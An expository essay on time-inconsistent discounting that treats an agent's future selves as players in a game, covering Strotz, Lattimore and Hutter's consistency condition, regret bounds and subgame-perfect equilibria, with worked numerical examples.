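# Modelling an agent's future selves as players in a game, each with its own discounting

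## The agent, its rewards and its discount vectors

Discounting means weighting a reward by when it arrives, usually with less weight the later it comes. Economists and computer scientists use it to turn a stream of rewards into one number, so that an agent, whether a person or a program, can compare plans. The weights can change as time passes. Someone may want to start saving next year and, when next year comes, want to put it off for another year, without having learned anything new. The usual advice to pick the best plan and follow it fails for such an agent, because its future self will not carry out the plan that is best today.

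One response is to treat the agent as many players instead of one. Each moment of choice has its own player, a "self" who controls only the action at that moment and discounts the future in its own way. The agent's life becomes a game among these selves. The economist Robert Strotz raised the underlying problem in 1955. The computer scientists Lattimore and Hutter stated the game in very general terms in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), and their definitions are the ones to start from.

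### Histories, policies and expected rewards

Time comes in steps, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step the agent takes one action from a finite set, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions, rewards and observations so far. The *environment* gives the probability of each possible next reward and observation, given the history and the agent's next action. Lattimore and Hutter simplify this slightly by assuming that the history and the action determine the next reward, so only the observations are random.

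A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history, including histories that the agent would never reach by following the rule. A game among selves needs actions for these unreached histories, because whether an earlier self should bring about a history depends partly on what a later self would do after it. For a single agent with settled preferences, specifying these actions seems unnecessary.

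Suppose a diner chooses between pizza and Chinese food every evening. Pizza gives a reward of 1.0 and Chinese food 0.8, but either gives 0.3 less if the diner also ate it the night before. The policy "always pizza" yields the rewards 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and so on, while "alternate, starting with pizza" yields 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and so on. Because the environment responds to the whole history, it can represent a diner getting sick of pizza. The simplest economic models cannot, because they treat the pleasure of each evening as independent of the evening before.

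The diner's world contains no chance. In a world with chance, following a policy π from a history h yields an *expected reward sequence*, with one number R(t) for each future step t. R(t) is the average reward at t over all the histories that could lead to that step, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of reaching a later history from h is the product of the environment's probabilities at each step on the way there.

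### Discount vectors and the value of a policy

The agent at step k, or *self k*, has a *discount vector*: a list of weights d(k,1), d(k,2), d(k,3) and so on, where d(k,t) is the weight that self k puts on a reward at step t. The value of policy π to self k, standing at history h, is

V(k) = Σ d(k,t) · R(t), summed over all t ≥ k.

If the diner's first self puts weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on the first three evenings and none on later ones, alternating is worth 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.65 and eating pizza throughout is worth 1.525. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes both values but not their order, so only the ratios between weights matter. Weights on steps before k have no effect, since those rewards are in the past.

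The sum can have infinitely many terms, but it is finite whenever the weights add up to a finite total. For other weights, Lattimore and Hutter allow only environments in which the remaining discounted reward tends to zero over time, whatever policy the agent follows.

The *discount matrix* has the vectors of all the selves as its columns, so it completely describes how the agent's weighting changes over its life. The standard model in economics, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, allows only a narrow class of these matrices. In that model, a reward's weight depends only on how far away the reward is, so d(k,t) is a function of t − k and the same vector moves forward with the agent. This is called *sliding discounting*. Its best-known form is geometric (economists also say exponential) discounting, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on for some factor γ between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter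 drop the restriction and let each self have any vector.

### A plan that the agent abandons

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how selves come to disagree. The agent can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or a reward of 110 at step 4. (Steps here are counted from 0, and dividing both rewards by 110 would bring them into the range from 0 to 1 without changing any self's preference.) Each self discounts geometrically, self 0 with a factor of 0.95 and self 1 with a factor of 0.75.

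| | 100 at step 3 | 110 at step 4 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 0, factor 0.95 | 100 × 0.95³ ≈ 85.7 | 110 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 89.6 | 110 |
| Self 1, factor 0.75 | 100 × 0.75² ≈ 56.3 | 110 × 0.75³ ≈ 46.4 | 100 |

At step 0 the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. One step later, if it still has the choice, it does not wait, although it has learned nothing new and the rewards have not changed. Waiting one further step for ten per cent more is worthwhile only if the discount factor for that step exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91. The self at step 0 uses a factor above this threshold, and the self at step 1 uses one below it. An agent that always used either factor would never reverse its choice, because the comparison would come out the same however far away the rewards were.

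A reversal can happen even if the factor doesn't change. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which presents an earlier version of their theory, opens with this example. A sliding vector can produce this reversal if its weights fall steeply over the first step and gently afterwards. Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) for a positive constant κ, have roughly that shape. *Quasi-hyperbolic* weights do too, and are much easier to calculate with. They are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. The factor δ does the ordinary discounting from step to step, and β reduces the weight of everything after the present.

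*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) plots these weights for β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. Applied to days and to the two sums of money, those numbers make $100 in 30 days worth about 44.4 and $110 in 31 days about 48.3, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110, now subject to β, only 65.3, so the agent prefers the $100. The extra day reduces a reward's value by one per cent when both dates are in the future, but by about 41 per cent when the earlier date arrives.

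Gan and colleagues point out that these are two ways of being inconsistent. The quasi-hyperbolic agent keeps one set of weights all its life and treats near and distant steps differently. Their agent applies the same discount factor to every future step at any one moment, but that factor changes with age. A discount matrix can represent either pattern or a mixture.

### Precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents

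The agent's behaviour depends on the weights, on what it can commit itself to, and on what it knows about its later selves. The literature has three standard accounts of what the agent will do.

A *precommitted* policy is the best policy by the first self's vector, and every later self follows it even if its own vector favours another. Under a *naive* policy, each self finds its own best plan, assumes that later selves will follow it, and takes the plan's next action. The following self does the same with different weights. (Lattimore and Hutter call this the "mixed policy", which is confusing because a mixed strategy in game theory is one that randomises.) Under a *sophisticated* policy, each self makes the best choice it can given what later selves will actually do.

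When the only choice is between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4, the naive and the sophisticated agent both take the 100, though only the sophisticated agent foresees this. Their behaviour differs if self 0 can also take 88 immediately and forgo both later rewards. The precommitted agent turns down the 88 and waits for the 110, which self 0 values at 89.6. The naive agent also turns down the 88 because it expects to wait for the 110, but it changes its mind at step 1 and takes the 100, which self 0 values at only 85.7. The sophisticated agent foresees this change of mind and takes the 88.

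Foresight therefore helps self 0 but hurts self 1, which has nothing left to choose. The naive agent would have left self 1 a reward that self 1 values at 56.3. Sophistication does not always help a person overall, either. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, studied people who give extra weight to the present and must do some activity exactly once. Naive people put off activities with an immediate cost, and sophistication reduces the delay. When the activity brings an immediate reward, people tend to do it too soon, and sophistication makes this problem worse.

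### Games, subgames and equilibrium

The sophisticated policy is where game theory comes in. An *extensive game* describes a situation in which players move one after another. As Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, explain, it lets each player consider a plan of action at every point where a decision falls due, as well as at the start. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, lists four components, and each has a counterpart in the divided agent:

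- The players are the selves, one for each time-step.
- The terminal histories, meaning the complete courses that play can take, are the possible records of the agent's whole life.
- The player function, which gives the player who moves after each partial history, assigns the move at step k to self k and to nobody else.
- The preferences of self k come from applying its own discount vector to the rewards.

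The environment's probabilities also affect which history occurs. Each self moves only once, but its strategy must cover every history that could lead to its step, so the strategies of all the selves together make up exactly one policy.

A *subgame* is what remains of the game after some history. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

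Subgame perfection rules out plans that a later self would not want to carry out. If the immediate reward in the last example were 90 instead of 88, self 0 would prefer it to both later rewards and take it, so self 1 would never get to choose between 100 and 110. A policy under which self 1 *would have* waited for the 110 is then a Nash equilibrium, because no self loses anything by a plan that is never used. It is not subgame-perfect, because self 1 would do better to take the 100 if it did get to choose. With the reward at 88, this difference matters in practice, because self 0 would be relying on self 1 to wait, and under subgame perfection it can rely only on what self 1 will actually want to do. A sophisticated policy is therefore the same thing as a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between selves.

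### From Strotz to arbitrary discount vectors

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time. He separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure a special weight. Champagne on 26 September may matter because that day is the person's birthday, and this weight stays the same as the date approaches. It may also matter because the day is a certain distance away, and this weight may change. Only weighting by distance can lead the person to abandon the plan that once looked best, and Strotz showed that it generally will unless the discounting is geometric. He considered it rational either to bind oneself to the plan or to choose a plan that allows for one's later disobedience. His remark that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" came close to the central idea of the game,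 though he did not write one down formally.

Robert Pollak distinguished naive from sophisticated agents in 1968. He and Strotz described the sophisticated agent's choice as "the best plan that he would actually follow" (quoted in Bernheim and Ray, 1986, *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*). Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied a game of the same form between successive generations, each of which decides how much to save and cares imperfectly about later ones. They introduced the quasi-hyperbolic weights, in which β measures how far a generation favours itself over all its descendants. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, used the same weights but replaced the generations with the selves of one person over a finite life. In 1997 he described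 the game between temporal selves as standard practice for such preferences.

All of these models have sliding weights, and most are about consumption and saving. Lattimore and Hutter removed both limits. They use the general environments defined above, which can involve chance and depend on the past in any way, and they let the agent's weighting change arbitrarily with its age. One reason they give is that children plan a few months ahead while adults think about retirement, so a model of a human life needs a horizon that can lengthen. Their other reason, from machine learning, is that an agent that discounts geometrically has no incentive to explore beyond a certain point, because the benefit of what it would learn arrives too late to count for much. A more farsighted vector can restore the incentive. This generality makes it harder to check whether the agent's selves conflict. With sliding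 weights, the modeller only has to check whether one vector is geometric, but an arbitrary matrix has a separate column for every self, and any two columns may conflict.

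## Testing whether the selves disagree

A modeller can test whether the selves disagree by comparing each column with the first, without comparing every pair. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the selves agree in every environment exactly when each self's column is a positive multiple of the first self's, over the steps still ahead of that self. In that case, the plan that is best for the first self remains best for all the others. The precommitted, naive and sophisticated policies then have the same value to every self, so the agent does not need the game.

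### The condition and its proof

A discount matrix is *time-consistent* if, in every environment, any two selves agree on which policies are best from the later self's step onwards. The condition for this is that for every self k there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k,t) = α(k) · d(1,t) for all t ≥ k.

The condition is sufficient for the selves to agree. If it holds, then at any history from step k onwards the value of a policy to self k is Σ d(k,t) · R(t) = α(k) · Σ d(1,t) · R(t), which is α(k) times its value to self 1. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so self k and self 1 rank all policies the same way. Any two later selves also agree, because each agrees with self 1.

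For the other direction, if the condition fails for some self k, then self k and self 1 disagree in the following environment. Nothing happens before step k, when the agent chooses between a reward of r at step t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later step t₂. A self prefers to wait if the ratio of its weight on t₂ to its weight on t₁ exceeds r. Since the two vectors are not multiples of each other, we can choose t₁ and t₂ so that the two selves have different ratios. If r is halfway between those ratios, the self with the higher ratio prefers to wait, and the other prefers the reward of r at t₁.

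Weights of zero need separate treatment. If one self puts positive weight on a step and the other puts none, the test can be a choice between a reward of 1 at that step and no reward. The first self wants the reward and the second is indifferent, so they differ about which policies are best.

The published proof has a small gap. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, but r can exceed 1 if the selves give more weight to t₂ than to t₁. Dividing both rewards by r closes the gap without changing any preference. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) instead chose two rewards that leave self 1 indifferent. Self k must then be indifferent too, so its ratio must be the same.

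The choice between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4 has exactly this form, with r = 100/110.

Suppose all the weights are positive, and let d(k,t+1)/d(k,t) be the factor that self k applies between step t and step t + 1. The matrix is time-consistent if and only if, for each t, every self up to and including self t applies the same factor. This factor may differ from one t to the next.

### Weighting by distance and by date

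Strotz's result about geometric discounting follows in a few lines. With sliding weights, d(k,t) = f(t − k) for some function f. On steps 2, 3, 4 and so on, self 2 has the weights f(0), f(1), f(2), while self 1 has f(1), f(2), f(3). By the condition, f(0) = α · f(1), f(1) = α · f(2), and so on without end. Each weight is therefore 1/α times the one before, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α. (Equal weights on all steps are the limiting case γ = 1.)

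Strotz reached the result differently, in continuous time. A person with a fixed stock to consume does best to equalise discounted marginal utility across dates, which means that the satisfaction from a little more consumption, multiplied by the date's weight, should be the same at every date. When the person plans again later, the discount function has shifted, and the old plan still meets this requirement only if the function falls at a constant proportional rate. In his illustration, someone decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958, and confirms the decision in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years is still the same. He then extended the argument to more general utility functions and constraints, and noted that the discount functions of different moments must be positive multiples of one another, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition applied to sliding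 weights.

Economists and computer scientists often shorten the result to "only geometric discounting is time-consistent", as Gan and colleagues do. This is true when weights depend only on distance from the present, but Strotz also let them depend on the calendar date, as in his example of birthday champagne. In the notation used here, his weights are f(t − k) · w(t), where f depends on distance and w on the date. Every self shares w(t), so it cancels when two selves are compared. Consistency therefore requires f to be geometric but does not restrict w.

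A geometric f multiplied by an arbitrary w amounts to an arbitrary weight for each date, multiplied by a number that depends only on when the person decides. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, therefore calls the exponential form in Strotz's theorem "a mathematical artefact". He proves that a person who spreads consumption over a lifetime is time-consistent if and only if the date of decision and the date of consumption enter as separate factors. For discount weights, he credits the first proof to Burness (1976), in *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making*. The separate factors are the α(k) and d(1,t) of the condition above, so economists had this result 35 years before Lattimore and Hutter proved it for a much wider class of environments.

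Drouhin also has an example that looks hyperbolic and is nevertheless consistent. In discrete steps its weights are d(k,t) = k/t. Compare it with ordinary hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1:

| | Self 1, on steps 1, 2, 3, 4 | Self 2, on steps 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights k/t | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 |
| Hyperbolic weights | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |

The agent whose self k gives step t a weight of k/t has the same first self as the hyperbolic agent. In the k/t agent, self 2's weights on the remaining steps are twice self 1's, so the two selves agree. In the hyperbolic agent, self 2 restarts the sequence at step 2, so it conflicts with self 1. To tell whether an agent is consistent, the modeller therefore needs to know both the first self's discount vector and how that vector changes over time.

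### Common discount matrices

Most of the matrices in the table below come from a catalogue by Lattimore and Hutter. The middle columns show whether the weights slide and whether each self's vector is geometric.

| Discounting | Weight d(k,t) | Sliding? | Each vector geometric? | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | yes | yes | yes |
| Constant horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | yes | no | no |
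| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | yes | no | no |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = k, otherwise βδ^(t−k) | yes | no | no |
| Geometric with own factor | γ(k)^(t−k) | no | yes | no |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | no | no | yes |
| Power | t^(−β), with β > 1 | no | no | yes |

No row has exactly two yeses, because any two of these properties imply the third. Halevy (2015) proved this in *Time Consistency* for preferences over dated payments in general, without assuming that anyone adds up weighted rewards. For discount matrices, the proof has three short cases. If the weights slide and one vector is geometric, every self uses the same factor everywhere, so they agree. If the weights slide and the selves agree, the vector is geometric by Strotz's result. If every vector is geometric and the selves agree, they must share a single factor, so the weights slide.

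An agent with a *constant horizon* counts the next H steps equally and ignores everything later. Self 1 gives no weight to step H + 1 but self 2 gives it full weight, so they disagree about whether to sacrifice anything for a reward there. In some environments, such an agent postpones a reward forever. With a *fixed lifetime*, every self counts rewards up to the same final step, so the selves agree, but the modeller has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

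*Power* discounting shows that an agent can become more farsighted with age without its selves disagreeing. With β = 2, the factor between the present step and the next is 0.25 for self 1, about 0.83 for self 10 and about 0.98 for self 100. Older selves look further ahead, roughly in proportion to their age. They don't disagree with self 1, because self 1 already applies the factor 0.98 between steps 100 and 101.

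In Gan and colleagues' model, by contrast, each self applies its own factor to the whole future, so the selves agree only if all their factors are equal. A modeller who writes "a discount factor that varies over time" therefore has to say whether the factor depends on the self or on the date. Suppose it depended on the date, and every self applied 0.95 between steps 0 and 1 and 0.75 between all later steps. Self 0 would then value 100 at step 3 at about 53.4 and 110 at step 4 at about 44.1. It would choose the 100, as self 1 does, so there would be no reversal. The factor would still be lower at step 1 than at step 0, but self 0 would already have used the lower factor when valuing later rewards.

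Mixing geometric discount vectors can also make the selves disagree. The average of 0.95ⁿ and 0.75ⁿ falls by 15 per cent over the first step and by a smaller percentage over each later one, so the selves disagree if each applies this average from its own present. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) finds a related problem in public planning, where the allocation a planner would like to impose is time-inconsistent if the social discount rate differs from the private one.

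The test assumes that every self may reconsider the plan. In *Time Discounting and Time Consistency*, Dimitri and van Eijck imagine an employer who reviews a salesman's contract only once every 12 months, so only the selves at those reviews have to agree. With sliding monthly weights, they agree if the weight at distance n + 12 is always the same fraction of the weight at distance n. The weights within each year may follow any pattern. Dimitri and van Eijck's own formula exempts the weight on the present step from the fixed-fraction rule, so a choice that involves an immediate reward can still reverse.

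### Reading a matrix off people's choices

Halevy's result implies that a questionnaire given on a single day cannot show whether someone is time-consistent. A person who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, has discount weights that are not geometric. The selves conflict over the later choice if, when the 30 days have passed, the person prefers the immediate $100. The usual inference assumes that this will happen, because it assumes that the person applies the same weights to the same delays whatever the day.

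Halevy tested the assumption on students at the University of British Columbia. The students first stated how much they would need to be paid to wait a week for $100, both if it was available immediately and if it was available in four weeks. Four weeks later, they answered the first question again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time-consistent, because they required the same amount both times for the wait between weeks four and five.

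The first day's answers were a poor guide to which students were consistent. That day, 66 students asked for the same amount for both waits, which would make them consistent if their discounting depended only on how far away a payment was, but 25 of them later changed their answer. The other 51 asked for different amounts, and 15 of them kept to their original answer for the later wait. Inferring consistency from the first day alone would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students, about a third.

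A student's answer can change for reasons other than a change of discount vector. Some students refused to wait for any amount on offer, and Halevy suggests they may have been short of cash at the time. If so, their circumstances had changed, and a model with a fixed matrix and a richer environment might fit better than a game between selves.

### Inconsistent matrices without conflict

Time-consistency requires agreement in *every* environment. A modeller usually cares about only one or a few, and the selves may still agree in those even if the matrix is inconsistent. In the example from Gan and colleagues, the selves with factors 0.95 and 0.75 disagree only if the reward at step 4 is between about 105.3 and 133.3. Both take the 100 at step 3 if the later reward is 104, and both wait if it is 140.

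We can check a particular environment by finding the plan that is best for self 1 and asking, at each history the plan can reach, whether the self who acts there also considers the rest of the plan the best available. If the answer is always yes, the game adds nothing, because each self already gets the most it could by its own discount vector and could not gain by departing from the plan, whatever the later selves would do in response. The check works whether or not the discount matrix as a whole is consistent.

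Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, study this situation for someone who consumes a single good. They give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choices coincide and look like the choices of a person whose tastes never change. They call the plan effectively consistent because the person never revises it. Game-playing programs may be another case. Many search a fixed number of moves ahead, which gives them a constant horizon, yet Lattimore and Hutter remark that seriously inconsistent play seems rare in practice. They presume, without measurements, that this is because few strategic games keep offering a slightly better reward for one more step of delay.

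### What a small disagreement costs

Computers round numbers, so even a program with geometric weights may have selves that differ slightly. Lattimore and Hutter therefore asked how much a nearly consistent agent can lose. They measure the loss by *regret*: the value to self 1 of the precommitted policy, minus the value to self 1 of the naive policy. The distance between the vectors of two neighbouring selves is

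Δ(k) = Σ |d(k,t) − d(k+1,t)|, summed over all t ≥ k + 1.

Choose a small number ε, and let T be the first step from which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε to self 1, whatever policy the agent follows. Then

regret ≤ ε + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T − 1).

To see why, call the *shortfall* of self k the value of its own best plan minus the value of what the agent will actually do, both measured with self k's vector. The shortfall of self 1 is the regret. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so using self k + 1's vector instead of self k's changes the difference in value between two policies by at most Δ(k). Self k + 1 also values its own best plan at least as highly as the plan it takes over. The shortfall of self k is therefore at most Δ(k) plus the shortfall of self k + 1. Applying this repeatedly from self 1 onwards bounds the regret by the sum of the distances.

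The last step of the published proof is flawed because it applies self 1's horizon to self T, who may care about rewards much further away. A small repair is to suppose that the agent instead carries out self T − 1's plan from step T onwards. This changes only rewards that are worth at most ε to self 1 and leaves self T − 1 with no shortfall, so the bound holds even without its last term, Δ(T − 1).

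Anyone who uses the bound should rescale the vectors first, because multiplying a self's weights by a constant changes Δ without changing what the agent does. With sliding geometric weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, every Δ(k) equals 1, so the bound grows with each step even though the regret is zero. Multiplying self k's vector by γ^(k−1) makes neighbouring vectors coincide on the remaining steps, so the bound is also zero.

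Lattimore and Hutter apply the bound to a program that would like to use a consistent matrix but can compute only N steps ahead. Self k then has the weight d(1,t) on the steps from k to k + N − 1, and zero on later ones. The vectors of selves k and k + 1 differ at a single step, k + N, which has just come into view, so Δ(k) = d(1,k+N). Self 1 puts no weight on anything after step N, so T = N + 1 with ε = 0, and

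regret ≤ d(1,N+1) + d(1,N+2) + … + d(1,2N).

(The sum in the paper runs from N to 2N − 2, which is an indexing error.) For weights of 0.9^t, the bound is about 0.96 with a lookahead of 20 steps and 0.05 with 50. Self 1 could obtain at most 7.9 within the shorter horizon and 9.0 within the longer one, so the loss is at most 12 per cent with 20 steps and half a per cent with 50.

These figures use the shortened vector to value the outcome. Under the full vector, the program may also lose rewards beyond its first horizon, worth at most another 1.09 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. If the full weights have a finite sum, a long enough lookahead makes the loss arbitrarily small under either vector.

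The bound is less reassuring for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. After rescaling, the vectors of neighbouring selves differ only at the later self's present step, and the bound adds up to (1 − β)δ/(1 − δ). With β = 0.99 and δ = 0.99, this is 0.99 out of a possible 99 or so, and the modeller can safely ignore the conflict. With the same δ and β = 0.6, the value Laibson plotted, it is 39.6 out of a possible 60.4, which leaves open whether the agent loses much.

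Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no smaller bound of this kind would hold in general. In their worst case, the agent can leave the main path at any step and then collect a reward just below 1 at every step, with slightly larger rewards the later it leaves. Each self gives no weight to its own step and equal weight to the later steps before T, so it loses nothing by waiting one more step and gains slightly larger rewards. Self 1 plans to leave at step 2, but every later self waits, and the agent ends with nothing that self 1 values. The regret is (T − 2)(1 − α) and the bound is T − 2 + 2α, so a small enough α brings them as close together as one likes.

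The environment in that proof was designed to make the agent do badly, and Lattimore and Hutter leave open which environment is worst for a given matrix. Their bound also applies only to naive agents. When the bound is large, a modeller has to work out what the selves would do in the environment being modelled, including what they would do if they foresaw one another's choices.

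## Setting up the game and solving it backwards

To predict how selves who foresee one another's choices will act, a modeller turns the environment and the discount matrix into a game and solves it from the last move to the first. This method, *backward induction*, requires a last move, so we assume the agent acts for T steps and then stops.

### Players, moves and payoffs

The players are selves 1 to T. Self k's strategy is a list with one action for every history of k − 1 steps. The lists grow quickly with k. With two actions and two possible observations at every step, self 10's list has 4⁹ = 262,144 entries.

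Gan and colleagues keep the lists short by using a *Markov decision process*, an environment in which the next reward and state depend only on the present state and action. The agent always observes the state, so each self needs only one action per state. The whole policy is then a table with a row for each state and a column for each step. The columns can differ even if the environment works the same way at every step, because the selves choosing the actions weight the future differently.

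After self k acts, the environment draws the next observation. Game theorists usually represent this draw as a move by an extra player, nature, who has no preferences and randomises with fixed probabilities. Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, instead uses a single lottery that selects one of many decision trees at the start, and the players gradually learn more about the tree they are in. Rapsch does this because nature's moves cannot properly represent some kinds of continuous-time noise, such as Brownian motion. With discrete time steps and finitely many observations, either representation works.

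When the game ends, each self's payoff is the sum of the agent's rewards, weighted by that self's discount vector. Weights on past steps make no difference, so an asterisk stands for them below.

### An example with three steps

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the game with two choices. Self 1 can stop, which yields a reward of 4 immediately and nothing afterwards, or continue, which yields 1. If self 1 continues, self 2 can take a reward of 3 at step 2 and nothing at step 3, or wait, which yields 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. Self 3 has nothing to decide. Self 1 has the discount vector (2, 1, 2) and self 2 has (*, 3, 1).

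| Course of play | Rewards | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2, from step 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 2×4 = 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 | 3×3 = 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 2×1 + 1×1 + 2×3 = 9 | 3×1 + 1×3 = 6 |

Waiting gives up 2 at step 2 to gain 3 at step 3. A self prefers to wait if the ratio of its weight on step 3 to its weight on step 2 is more than two-thirds. This ratio is 2 for self 1 and one-third for self 2, so self 1 prefers to wait and self 2 does not.

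Backward induction starts with self 2, who values taking the 3 at 9 and waiting at 6, and so takes the 3. Self 1 can therefore get 8 by stopping or 5 by continuing, so the sophisticated policy is to stop. The precommitted policy is to continue and then wait, which is worth 9 to self 1, so self 1 would give up as much as 1 unit of value to bind self 2 to waiting. A naive self 1 continues because it expects to get 9, but self 2 takes the 3 and self 1 gets 5.

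How much foresight helps depends on the reward for stopping. If that reward is s, the sophisticated agent stops when 2s is more than 5, and the naive agent stops when 2s is more than 9. They behave differently only if s is between 2.5 and 4.5.

The sophisticated outcome is worse for both selves than having self 1 continue and self 2 wait. Self 1 would then get a value of 9 instead of 8, and self 2 would get 6 instead of 0 over its remaining steps. But self 2 cannot credibly promise to wait, because once self 1 has continued, self 2 does better by taking the 3.

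The example contains a misprint, both in the 2013 paper and in Lattimore and Hutter's earlier version. Both versions justify self 2's choice by the inequality d² · r′ > d¹ · r″, where the superscripts number the selves, r′ is the sequence 1, 3, 0 and r″ is 1, 1, 3. This compares self 2's value for r′ with self 1's value for r″. If self 2 gives past rewards no weight, the inequality reads 9 > 9, which is false. The right-hand side should be d² · r″, which makes the inequality 9 > 6. Comparing values between selves is meaningless in any case, because the scale of each self's vector is arbitrary.

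### The equilibrium condition

Write V(k, π, h) for the value to self k of following policy π from history h onwards. Lattimore and Hutter define a subgame-perfect equilibrium policy as a policy π for which

V(k, π, h) ≥ V(k, π′, h)

for every self k, every history h at which self k moves, and every policy π′ that differs from π only in self k's actions.

The inequality must hold even at histories that π never reaches. Otherwise, as Gan and colleagues point out, the definition has the same form as that of a Nash equilibrium, because each player moves at only one step.

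In the example, the sophisticated policy is for self 1 to stop and self 2 to take the 3 if it gets to move. This policy meets the condition because self 1 would get 5 instead of 8 by continuing, and self 2 would get 6 instead of 9 by waiting. It is also the only Nash equilibrium in which neither self randomises. If self 2's strategy were to wait, self 1 would continue, and self 2 would then want to take the 3.

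*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) expresses the same idea by comparing π with a policy that follows π′ for one step and π from then on. In that model, selves in the same state face the same problem, so one set of comparisons covers all of them.

In most games a player moves more than once and could change several actions together, so a theorem is needed to show that checking single changes is enough. *Game Theory* (2013), a set of lecture slides from the University of Freiburg, states this *one-deviation property* for games with a finite horizon and perfect information: a set of strategies is subgame-perfect if and only if no player can gain by changing one action at one history.

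To see why, suppose a player could gain by changing several actions. If the last change in some course of play makes the player better off from that point on, it is a profitable single change. If it doesn't, the player can undo it without being worse off and still have a profitable deviation with one fewer change. Repeating this must eventually lead to a single profitable change.

This theorem is unnecessary here, because each self has only one action to change in any course of play. Its proof would also fail for several selves, since it assumes that the same preferences apply to all the changes. In the example, self 1 would get 9 instead of 8 if both selves changed their actions. But the last change, from taking the 3 to waiting, benefits self 1 and not self 2, who would have to make it. A policy can therefore satisfy the equilibrium condition without being the best policy for self 1.

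### Other ways to divide the agent

Harold Kuhn divided players into separate agents in 1953 for another purpose. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, describe his *agent form* of a game, in which a different agent controls each of a player's information sets. An information set is a group of histories that the player cannot tell apart when choosing. All of a player's agents receive that player's payoff.

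Reinhard Selten used a similar device, the "agent normal form", in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, the paper that introduced the term "subgame perfect". The ordinary normal form lists the payoffs for every combination of complete strategies. Selten considered it inadequate for his purpose because it does not show whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect.

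Each self in Lattimore and Hutter's game sees the whole history, so every history is a separate information set. Kuhn's method would therefore divide self k further, into one agent for each history at which it moves. This doesn't change the equilibrium condition, because only one of these agents moves in any course of play, and its action doesn't affect what the others could obtain.

*Player splitting in extensive form games* (2000) calls a division "independent" if each path through the game contains at most one agent of each player. Dividing self k by history is independent in this sense, but dividing the whole agent into selves is not, because every self moves on every path. The division into selves can therefore change the set of Nash equilibria, even if the selves have the same payoff.

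Suppose, for example, that both selves in the three-step game used self 1's vector. It would still be a Nash equilibrium for self 1 to stop and self 2 to plan to take the 3. Self 1 could gain by continuing only if self 2 also changed its action, and self 2 would have no reason to change an action it never gets to take. A single player controlling both moves would change both and get 9 instead of 8.

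Subgame perfection removes this equilibrium. If self 2 did get to move, waiting would be worth 9 to it and taking the 3 would be worth 5, so it would wait, and self 1 would continue. More generally, the one-deviation property implies that if the selves have the same payoff and the game is finite, their subgame-perfect policies are exactly those that a single agent would consider best at every history. Lambert and colleagues make the same point about players with perfect recall, who never forget what they knew or did. Letting such players control only their immediate action does not change the outcome.

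This guarantee does not hold when the selves have different payoffs, because a later self may refuse to carry out an earlier self's plan even though it understands the plan and why the earlier self preferred it. Selves that share the same payoff can fail only by not coordinating, and backward induction prevents that.

The players can also be generations, as in Phelps and Pollak's model of saving. If every generation makes one decision, the game has the same form as a game between selves. A generation that lives through several steps makes several decisions, so the modeller has to specify whether its members act together. Gan and colleagues cite a paper by Nowak (2010) on a game between "internally cooperating generations", where each player is a generation whose members do act together.

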